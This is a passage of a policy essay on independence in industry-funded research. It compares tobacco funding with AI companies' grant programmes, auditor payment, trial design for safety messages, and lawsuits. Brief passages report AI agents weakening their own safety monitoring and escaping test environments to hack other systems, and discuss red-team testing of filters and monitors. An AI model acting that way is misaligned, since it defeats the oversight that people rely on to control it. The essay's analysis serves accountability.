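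In 2023 Philip Morris International ended the pledge with a final payment of $122.5 million, enough to fund the foundation at $17.5 million a year for seven years. Under the original terms, the company would have owed $480 million for 2024 to 2029. This made the foundation more independent in one respect, because the company could no longer threaten to withhold future payments. The foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking in May 2024, and its leaders promised not to seek or accept more tobacco money.

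*Foundation For A Smoke-Free World Tax Return Suggests Little Has Changed*, by the campaign group Expose Tobacco, points out that the bylaws do not clearly define that promise. The group's later brief, *Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual* (2025), found no large new donors in the organisation's 2024 tax return. In *PMI-funded foundation for a smoke-free world* (2024), some of the researchers behind the 2009 criteria tried to apply them to the foundation under its new terms, but could not reach a verdict because the foundation had not published enough about its governance and how it made decisions.

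The foundation's conduct is also evidence of how independent it is. Legg (2023) and her colleagues collected documents on its activities from 2017 to 2021 and compared them with earlier ways industries had influenced science. According to Tobacco Tactics, they found several similarities, including research that favoured the industry and grants to critics of science that threatened the industry's profits. Tobacco Tactics, Legg, and Gilmore and her colleagues are all based at the University of Bath, so they do not independently confirm one another. The payments and the change of wording are stronger evidence, because they appear in the foundation's own tax returns and agreements.

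### Why disclosure is not enough

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World named Philip Morris International as its funder, published its founding documents and filed public tax returns. Despite this openness, the company could still cut the payments.

Disclosing who funded a study helps readers decide how sceptical to be, but it doesn't change who picks the questions, and readers cannot correct for a study that nobody carried out. Suppose a company funds ten honest studies of its product, and six have results it likes. If all six are published but only one of the other four is, readers see six favourable results out of seven, or 86%, when the true share is 60%. The picture would be just as misleading even if every published paper correctly named its funder.

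Gilmore and her colleagues add that declaring a conflict does not reduce the bias it causes and may even increase it. This may be because people who declare an interest feel freer to act on it, while their readers take the declaration as a sign of honesty. Disclosure rules are also easy to evade, since a company can send money through an intermediary and some researchers do not declare their funding.

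The journal *Tobacco Control* eventually decided that disclosure was not enough and stopped publishing research funded by tobacco companies. In *Changing Tobacco Control's policy on tobacco industry-funded research*, its editor, Malone (2013), acknowledged the more usual view that a journal should welcome any good study that passes peer review and names its funders. A ban like this will sometimes exclude sound work. It makes most sense for an industry with a long record of misusing science, and AI companies do not have a comparable record.

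### A checklist for two AI programmes

The two sets of criteria and the three institutions suggest seven conditions that outsiders can check. The conditions leave out feasibility because it does not affect whether an existing programme is independent. The table applies them to OpenAI's grants and to the AI Safety Fund. "Unknown" means that the announcements and calls for proposals do not give enough information to tell whether a condition is met.

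| Condition | OpenAI's teen research grants | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers compete openly under published criteria | Met | Met in the second round |
| People without ties to the sponsors choose the projects | Unmet | Unmet |
| Someone other than the sponsors sets the questions | Unmet | Unmet |
| Researchers own their data and may publish without approval | Unknown | Unknown |
| The programme guarantees that unfavourable results become public | Unmet | Unknown |
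| Sponsors cannot stop the money because of the results | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sponsors cannot use the programme for publicity or lobbying | Unknown | Unmet |

#### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers up to $1 million per project, and $5 million in all, for research on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI announced the grants on 8 September 2026, three weeks after it launched ChatGPT for Teens. The money comes from the company, not from the separate OpenAI Foundation.

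Researchers in any country can apply, and the call for proposals lists ten criteria for judging applications. One is whether readers could trust a project's findings, including any that reflect badly on AI companies. Applicants must also declare their financial ties to industry. A company that wanted only flattering results would have had little reason to include either provision.

But OpenAI decides who meets those criteria. A panel of "internal experts and advisors" reviews the proposals, while Cohen and colleagues would exclude anyone who works for the industry. Some advisers may come from outside the company, but OpenAI has not named an independent chair or given outsiders the final decision.

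OpenAI also set the questions, asking for work on emotional development, friendships, differences between groups of teenagers, and safeguards. These are sensible subjects, and a study of any of them could embarrass the company. But OpenAI also judges projects by how well they complement its own research, and it may prefer research involving ChatGPT. SmarterArticles points out that asking which features help teenagers is different from asking whether a chatbot designed to hold their attention can be safe for them at all. The call does not forbid the second question, but applicants who want the money have reason to choose the first.

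Grantees must send OpenAI a final report. The company strongly encourages them to publish but does not require it, so an unwelcome result could stay between the researcher and the company even if nobody suppressed it. The call lists no requirement to get permission before publishing, but successful applicants may have to sign a grant agreement. Its terms would determine whether they need permission, who owns the data, and whether OpenAI can withhold later payments.

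SmarterArticles also argues that OpenAI's timetable leaves time for a survey or some interviews but not for following teenagers over several years. OpenAI planned to notify the winners by 13 November and wants an interim update in the first three months of 2027. The criticism goes too far, because the update only has to describe progress, with early findings "where appropriate", and applicants propose their own completion dates. An early update could still be a problem if OpenAI used it to decide whether a project should continue.

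Under Adams's scheme, a researcher would have further reasons for caution. The money comes directly from the company, OpenAI's name is on the programme, and a $1 million grant could be most of a small laboratory's income. On the other hand, the researcher and the company may both want safer products, and the harm to teenagers from chatbots is less certain than the harm from cigarettes. A large university department with many funders could reasonably accept an offer that a young researcher with no other income should refuse.

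OpenAI accepted better terms two months later, in November, when it promised $2 million to a research network under an international coalition on children's rights and AI. According to OpenAI, the research teams control their conclusions, and the findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive. The company could therefore have made the same guarantees in September. It could still do so by publishing a standard agreement that gives grantees ownership of their data and the right to publish, and by letting an outside panel choose the projects.

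#### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. Three charitable organisations and Jaan Tallinn, an investor, also contributed, bringing the total to more than $10 million. The fund pays outside researchers to develop ways of testing advanced models for dangerous abilities.

The AI Safety Fund was somewhat separate from the companies from the start. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, administered it with help from an advisory committee. The committee included independent experts and people with grant-making experience, but also experts from AI companies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation*, a call for proposals the fund issued in December 2024,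 described the fund as "independent of its funders" and told applicants that criticising those funders would not disqualify them. It also required applicants to comply with a conflict of interest policy.

In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* confirms that the Forum now manages the fund directly. Member companies' fees fund the Forum, and their representatives make up its board, as its *Our mission* explains. The companies did not arrange Meridian's closure, so there is no reason to suspect a plan to take control. But the fund lost its main protection, an independent administrator, as soon as Meridian got into difficulties, and the Forum could have looked for a new one.

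The choice of projects has been more reassuring than the governance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that together received over $5 million in December 2025. One is a tool for catching AI agents that secretly work against their instructions, and others test whether models could help with biological or computer attacks. Such research can easily produce results that AI companies would not like.

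The same research is useful to the companies, which need better tests for their own models. Nobody should object to that, but it means we can't tell from the list whether the fund would support a project that only harmed its sponsors' interests, such as a study of how their lobbying affects safety laws. The Forum has said it will spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove "urgent bottlenecks", and it will decide what counts as one.

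When it announced the first grants in 2024, the Frontier Model Forum promised in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* to make the results public. It is unclear whether the promise covers later rounds or abandoned studies. Applicants in the second round could see a template of the grant agreement, which is the place to look for the rules on data, publication and payment.

The sponsors have already used the fund to improve their standing. At the launch, the Forum presented it as an important part of keeping the companies' 2023 promise to the White House to help outsiders find weaknesses in their systems. That fairly describes what the money was for, but it also gives the companies the kind of credit with a government that Cohen and colleagues wanted to limit, since officials may feel less need for a law if companies already appear to be paying for independent checks.

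### Who should pay the auditors?

An auditor of an AI company's models faces a harder version of the same problem, because its next contract may depend on the company it is judging. The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have let companies pay their evaluators as long as the amount did not depend on the results. Such a rule prevents companies from paying more for favourable results, but the prospect of future work could still influence the evaluator.

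Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a company and expects to keep the contract for five years. In the first year it finds a serious fault. It receives the full $2 million whatever it reports, so it complies with the rule that payment must not depend on findings. But if the company would replace the auditor after a harsh report, reporting the fault honestly would cost the auditor $8 million over the following four years.

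An arrangement like the Health Effects Institute's would remove most of that pressure. AI companies would pay into a common fund for a fixed term, preferably alongside a government, and an independent committee would assign an auditor to each company. The auditor would have to satisfy the committee to get more work. Companies would still have some influence if they could leave at the end of the term, so a compulsory fee would be safer.

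The AI Safety Fund could not do this job in its present form. One of its grantees, Apollo Research, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which helped to pay for the fund. An organisation that depends on AI companies for both grants and contracts has two reasons to avoid offending them. That does not make Apollo's work unreliable. Common Sense Media also takes money from OpenAI, and it gave ChatGPT its worst rating.

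An auditor needs access as well as money. A company that pays its full share can still show the auditor an older version of a model, delay access until just before a launch or refuse to supply records of earlier failures. The auditor's contract, or the law, would have to specify which models and records the auditor can examine and how much time it has. It should also let the auditor report publicly that a company has refused access.

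## How can one test whether a safety message reduces risk?

The best way to test a safety message is to compare people who receive it with similar people who do not, using a measure of harm chosen before the evaluator sees any results. Most evaluations show only that people saw a message or agreed with it. Such a comparison is impossible for rare disasters, so evaluators have to test the safeguards behind the message and check whether the company did what it promised.

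### Designing the evaluation

Suppose the maker of a chatbot runs a campaign urging parents to sign up for alerts, which tell them when their child has written to the chatbot about suicide. An evaluation would have five steps:

1. **Name the harm.** "Teen safety" is too vague to measure, but researchers can count teenagers who need medical treatment for self-harm within a year.
2. **State how the message should reduce it.** Parents have to notice the campaign, link their account to their child's, receive an alert in time and respond in a way that helps. The campaign fails if any of these things does not happen.
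3. **Fix the outcome measures in advance.** The evaluator publicly registers one main outcome, the date of measurement and the smallest improvement that would be worth having.
4. **Choose a comparison group.** The best method is to decide at random which families see the campaign.
5. **Publish whatever the result is.** The contract should give the evaluator that right before the work begins, and the sponsor should have no power to choose or punish the evaluator.

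Choosing the outcome in advance matters because an evaluator who measures enough things will find an improvement somewhere. If an evaluator measures 20 unrelated outcomes of a campaign that has no effect, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A company could then emphasize that result in its announcement.

The plan should also include possible harms from the alerts. A false alarm could start a family argument, and a teenager who knows that the chatbot may alert a parent might switch to another chatbot or stop asking for help.

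A company can hardly withhold suicide alerts from parents who have asked for them for the sake of a trial. But if it needs several weeks to introduce a new type of alert, it could choose at random which accounts get it first, without making anyone wait longer than in an ordinary release. A few weeks would be enough to find out whether alerts arrive and parents respond, but probably not whether the alerts reduce injuries. A national advertising campaign is best tested before launch, while there are still people who haven't seen it to serve as a comparison group.

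The evaluator should then compare everyone chosen to see the campaign with everyone who was not. Comparing parents who signed up with parents who did not would make the campaign look more effective than it is, because parents who sign up are probably more attentive to begin with.

### From reach to harm

A message can fail at several points between its publication and a fall in harm. The table follows the alert campaign through them.

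| Stage | What to measure | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many parents the campaign was shown to | Parents ignore it |
| Recall | How many remember it | The most worried parents remember it best, whatever its effect |
| Belief | How many know what the alerts do | Parents know about the alerts but never sign up |
| Behaviour | How many sign up and respond to an alert | The alert comes too late, or the response does not help |
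| Harm | How many teenagers hurt themselves | Something other than the campaign explains the change |

Published evidence about safety messages usually measures only reach or belief. Download counts for AI lessons measure reach, and pupils who agree that they know more about AI's risks are reporting a belief. The French test of pupils' prompts was unusual because it measured behaviour.

Public campaigns have the same difficulty. *Effects of a National Campaign on Youth Beliefs and Perceptions* (MacMonegle, Smith and colleagues, 2022) evaluated The Real Cost, a campaign against smoking and vaping run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its designers expected the advertisements to change beliefs, which would change intentions and then behaviour. Researchers surveyed about 3,300 young people in 2018, when they were 11 to 16, and again in 2019. The researchers showed participants the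 advertisements and asked how often they had seen each one in the past three months.

The survey also asked whether the young people agreed with statements about smoking and vaping. Three coders identified 30 statements that matched the advertisements and 11 that had nothing to do with them. Young people who had seen an advertisement more often were more likely to agree with 14 of the 30 matching statements. Exposure was associated with agreement on only one of the 11 unrelated statements, and that association was weak.

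Including unrelated statements costs little, and any company could copy this check. A teenager who simply disapproves of vaping will tend to agree with every criticism of it, so a pattern limited to the advertised points suggests that the advertisements had some influence. The check is weaker than random assignment because it depends on what people remember.

Some beliefs changed for reasons other than the campaign. The share of young people who thought that smoking would give them bad breath rose from 86.1% to 89.8%, although none of the advertisements mentioned this. The share who thought that vaping relieves stress rose from 33.3% to 42.9%. A simple comparison of opinions before and after a campaign is therefore weak evidence of the campaign's effect.

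Agreement with a safety message can rise even as the behaviour it warns against becomes more common. Between the two surveys, agreement rose significantly for 15 of the 17 advertised statements about vaping. Yet MacMonegle and colleagues report that the share of high-school-age teenagers who had vaped in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019. This does not prove that the campaign failed, because vaping might have grown even faster without it. Earlier studies had linked The Real Cost to fewer teenagers starting to smoke, which is better evidence of a benefit than any change in beliefs. Some of the newer study's researchers worked for the FDA, so the agency was helping to evaluate its own campaign.

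### What the sponsor gains

An evaluation of a company's safety campaign needs to measure trust in the company and support for regulating it, as well as the behaviour the campaign is meant to change. In the 2006 randomised trial of tobacco advertisements, teenagers' intentions to smoke did not change, but their opinion of the companies improved.

Parents ought to trust alerts that work, so more trust is not necessarily a bad result. The evaluator can compare what parents expect the alerts to do with what they actually do. Suppose the alerts catch 50% of dangerous conversations. If parents who have seen the campaign think on average that the figure is 80%, while other parents guess 55%, the campaign has made parents less accurate. This comparison measures safety-washing directly, without having to establish what the company intended. The evaluator could also ask whether parents who sign up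 check on their children less often, because that could cancel out the benefit.

Questions about regulation should name a particular rule, such as a legal duty to let outsiders test the alerts, because people who say they favour "more regulation" can mean very different things.

A trial can also separate the effect of a message from the effect of its sponsor. Researchers could randomly assign parents to see the company's advertisement, the same advertisement from a health agency, or neither. If both versions persuaded the same number of parents to sign up, but only the company's version reduced support for the rule, the agency should run the campaign and the company should pay for it.

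Legislators' opinions matter more than parents' for this purpose, but they are much harder to study because no one can run a useful trial on a single legislature. An evaluator can at least record whether the company mentions the campaign when it lobbies against a bill.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 teenagers, each from a different family, use the chatbot. Without the campaign, 5,000 of them (5%) would seriously harm themselves in a year, each after a dangerous conversation with the chatbot.

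- **Enrolment:** 10% of families sign up for alerts. If their children face the average risk, 500 of the 5,000 teenagers are in these families.
- **Detection:** the alerts catch half of the dangerous conversations, so the parents of 250 teenagers receive one. The alerts therefore cover 5% of the 5,000.
- **Response:** parents who receive an alert prevent the harm in 40% of cases, which protects 100 teenagers.

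The number harmed falls from 5,000 to 4,900, or from 5% of all teenagers to 4.9%. Preventing 100 serious injuries would easily justify a cheap campaign. But the company could truthfully announce that 10,000 families had signed up and that its alerts catch half of the dangerous conversations in those families. Few readers would guess from this that 98% of the harm remained. If half of the families would have signed up anyway, the campaign prevented only 50 of the 100 injuries.

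The benefit is much easier to detect among families who sign up. There the alerts catch half of the cases and parents prevent 40% of those, which lowers the rate of harm by a fifth, from 5% to 4%. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of harm in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.05 and 0.04, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0859 / 0.0001, or about 6,700 teenagers per group.

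Measuring the effect of a whole campaign to sign families up for alerts would be hard in one trial, because detecting a fall from 5% to 4.9% in the share of teenagers harmed takes about 740,000 teenagers per group. Two smaller trials would be more practical. One would test whether the campaign persuades families to sign up, and would need about 430 families per group to detect a rise in sign-ups from 5% to 10%. The other would test whether alerts reduce harm among families willing to use them. Multiplying the increase in sign-ups by the reduction in harm gives an estimate for the whole campaign, as long as the families it persuades resemble those in the alert trial. They may not, since the families of the teenagers most at risk could be the hardest to persuade.

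Trials that assign whole schools also have to be larger, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another. The required number of pupils is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between schools. With 200 pupils per school and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is 2.99. The trial would need about 20,000 pupils, or roughly 100 schools, in each group.

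A small trial can miss a real effect. With 500 teenagers per group, the chance of detecting the fall from 5% to 4% would be only about 12%. If the trial finds no significant difference, as is likely, critics should not treat that as proof that the alerts are useless. Nor should a company treat it as proof that they are harmless, because the trial would probably also miss an increase in harm of that size.

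The example also shows why the evaluation should include support for regulation. On the same assumptions, a law that switched alerts on for every family would prevent 1,000 of the 5,000 cases. If the law had a 50% chance of passing, the expected number prevented would be 500. If the campaign lowered that chance to 40% by persuading legislators that the problem is under control, there would be a 40% chance of preventing 1,000 cases and a 60% chance of preventing only the campaign's 100. The expected number would fall to 460, leaving teenagers worse off on average even though the campaign worked as advertised.

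### Risks too rare for a trial

Researchers cannot assign careful AI developers to some countries and careless ones to others, then compare how many suffer a catastrophe. They also cannot infer much from the absence of a catastrophe so far, because the risk might be one in a thousand each year. Evaluators can still look for evidence that particular safeguards work.

One way to test a safeguard is to have outsiders try to defeat it. If they make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 failed attempts, for example, attackers might still succeed 1% of the time. Showing that they succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 attempts without a success.

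That calculation assumes that the tests resemble real attacks. A determined attacker looks for the weakest point and tries again with whatever nearly worked, so testers need time and freedom to do the same. After the company fixes what they find, a different team should test the new version, because the company has just learned to block the first team's favourite methods.

Companies often rely on several safeguards. If a filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and a separate monitor misses 10% of what gets through, together they miss 1%. But if the tricks that get past the filter also get past the monitor, together they miss 10%. One failure can also disable another safeguard, as when OpenAI agents weakened their own safety monitoring in 2026. Outsiders therefore need to test the whole system as well as its parts.

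Incident records are another source of evidence, especially if they include near misses, which are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Researchers should compare rates, such as incidents per hour of use, because a company whose agents do ten times as much work will probably have more incidents. They can also estimate how many incidents are missing from a company's records by comparing two lists. If a company lists 60 incidents and outsiders working separately find 20, of which 15 are on the company's list, the company has recorded 75% of the incidents the outsiders found. If it recorded the same share of all incidents, there were about 80. The true number is probably higher, since the most conspicuous incidents are likely to appear on both lists.

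Finally, an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises. Anthropic, for example, promised to wait 14 days before using a new model in AI research, and records of who used the model, and for what, would show whether it did. This check works only if the company specified an action and a date. Keeping the promise might still hardly change the risk, because 14 days may be too short to discover a serious fault.

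None of these methods gives a believable percentage for the risk of catastrophe. If outside testers failed to defeat a safeguard in 300 attempts, a company can reasonably announce that, provided it also describes the testers' access and time, but the result doesn't justify claiming that its model is safe.

### Reaching a verdict

The table distinguishes three verdicts on a safety message. Each could be wrong, and the costs of the errors differ.

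| Verdict | When to reach it | What to do | Cost if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated reduction | A fair comparison finds less harm, and the company claims no more than that | Continue the programme and repeat the test when the product changes | People rely on something that does not protect them, and legislators may drop a better measure |
| Unproven benefit | Nobody has measured harm well enough to tell, and the company admits it | Set a date for a proper test and do not delay regulation in the meantime | A programme that works reaches too few people, or a harmful one continues until the test |
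| Safety-washing | The message leads people to expect more protection than the evidence shows they get | Make the company correct the message and repair the programme | A useful programme loses support, and other companies publish less for fear of the same accusation |

Whether a programme counts as safety-washing depends on what the company claims for it as well as on the programme itself. The benefit of Google DeepMind's lessons on AI is unproven. The gambling slogan "When the fun stops, stop" fits the term better, because its sponsor claimed a benefit that experiments did not find.

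A programme that fails a large trial is not safety-washing if the company reports the failure. The company should then end the programme or try something else.

A reduction in catastrophic risk normally cannot be demonstrated. The closest substitute is evidence that a safeguard has survived serious outside testing, which supports a claim about the safeguard but not about the overall risk.

The harm from waiting for proof also varies. Adding a hotline number to a chatbot's reply is cheap and unlikely to hurt anyone, so a company should not wait for a trial before doing it. A company that cites a programme as a reason to reject a law should meet a higher standard of proof, because a mistake could leave many more people unprotected. That burden is fair because the company holds most of the data and benefits if the law fails.

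### What can force evidence or a correction?

Consumer-protection law is the main legal tool against misleading safety claims in the United States. Federal law bans deceptive commercial practices, and states have similar laws. The usual federal test is whether a claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision, so a regulator can win without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. Advertisers also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

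These laws are most useful against specific claims. A court can decide whether a company's alerts arrive as advertised, but it can do little with a statement that the company cares about families. Enforcement could therefore encourage companies to be vague, unless other laws require them to publish results.

#### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, as Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company and Sam Altman of suppressing internal warnings and falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The suit's ten counts under Florida law include negligence, deceptive trade practices and, against the company alone, fraudulent misrepresentation, according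 to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

A federal judge had returned the case to state court by mid-September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). On 28 September Florida asked that court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the requested order would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT, and stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. News outlets had reported no ruling on the request by early December, so Florida's claims remain allegations.

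Only the request about misrepresentation would directly correct a safety message. To grant it, the court would have to decide which of OpenAI's statements are misleading. Outside tests of the product could help it decide. Barring minors would prevent some harm but would also deprive teenagers of whatever good the chatbot does them.

Florida's lawyers also used OpenAI's warnings against it, arguing that the company had publicly endorsed the kind of order they wanted: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This argument overstates OpenAI's position. The company had asked Congress for requirements on all the leading laboratories, but a Florida court order would stop only OpenAI.

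The case could be valuable even if Florida loses, because it might reveal whether OpenAI's staff gave warnings that contradicted the company's public assurances. A settlement before the two sides exchange documents might prevent that.

#### Corrections from tobacco companies

The corrective statements that Judge Kessler ordered from the tobacco companies took 11 years to reach newspapers and television. They were still accurate and useful when they appeared because the facts about smoking had not changed. An AI company might replace its product several times during an appeal that long, so courts would need to order corrections much sooner, perhaps through a temporary injunction like the one Florida wants.

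#### Meta's settlement

In 2023, the states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, accusing it of designing its platforms to encourage compulsive use by children and misleading the public about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and the two sides announced a settlement eight days later, on 26 August. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the court entered the judgment the same day. The judgment's deadlines have therefore been running since 27 August.

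Meta could pay a total of about $18 billion, including payments under a separate agreement with Texas, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Scientific American reports that about $5.3 billion of that depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar restrictions and matching the payment.

The terms of Meta's settlement include several elements that an evaluation needs. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes an independent auditor who has broad access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The settlement also prohibits misleading statements about Meta's safety features. Some duties are precise enough to check, such as responding within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports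 of harmful content.

A fast response to a report may not reduce harm. Similarly, the default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can lift, could reduce teenagers' time on Instagram without improving their sleep or mood if they spend the rest of the evening on TikTok. An evaluator should therefore measure their total time online and their well-being. According to Scientific American, the settlement creates a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, and that foundation could make these measurements.

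Meta quickly turned the settlement into a safety message, announcing it as "building on our longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens" (Meta, 2026). It said the protections would be truly effective only if YouTube and TikTok adopted them too. That may well be true, and it also pressures two competitors. Meta still faces thousands of similar suits by individuals and school districts (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026).

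#### The European Union's powers

The European Commission can examine an AI model without first winning a lawsuit. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The Next Web reported that month that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month, over AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such tests as research.

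These powers are well suited to rare and catastrophic risks, because officials can test a model before it causes a disaster. They are less suited to advertising campaigns and school lessons, because the effects depend on what parents and pupils do, and the Commission cannot discover that by inspecting a model.
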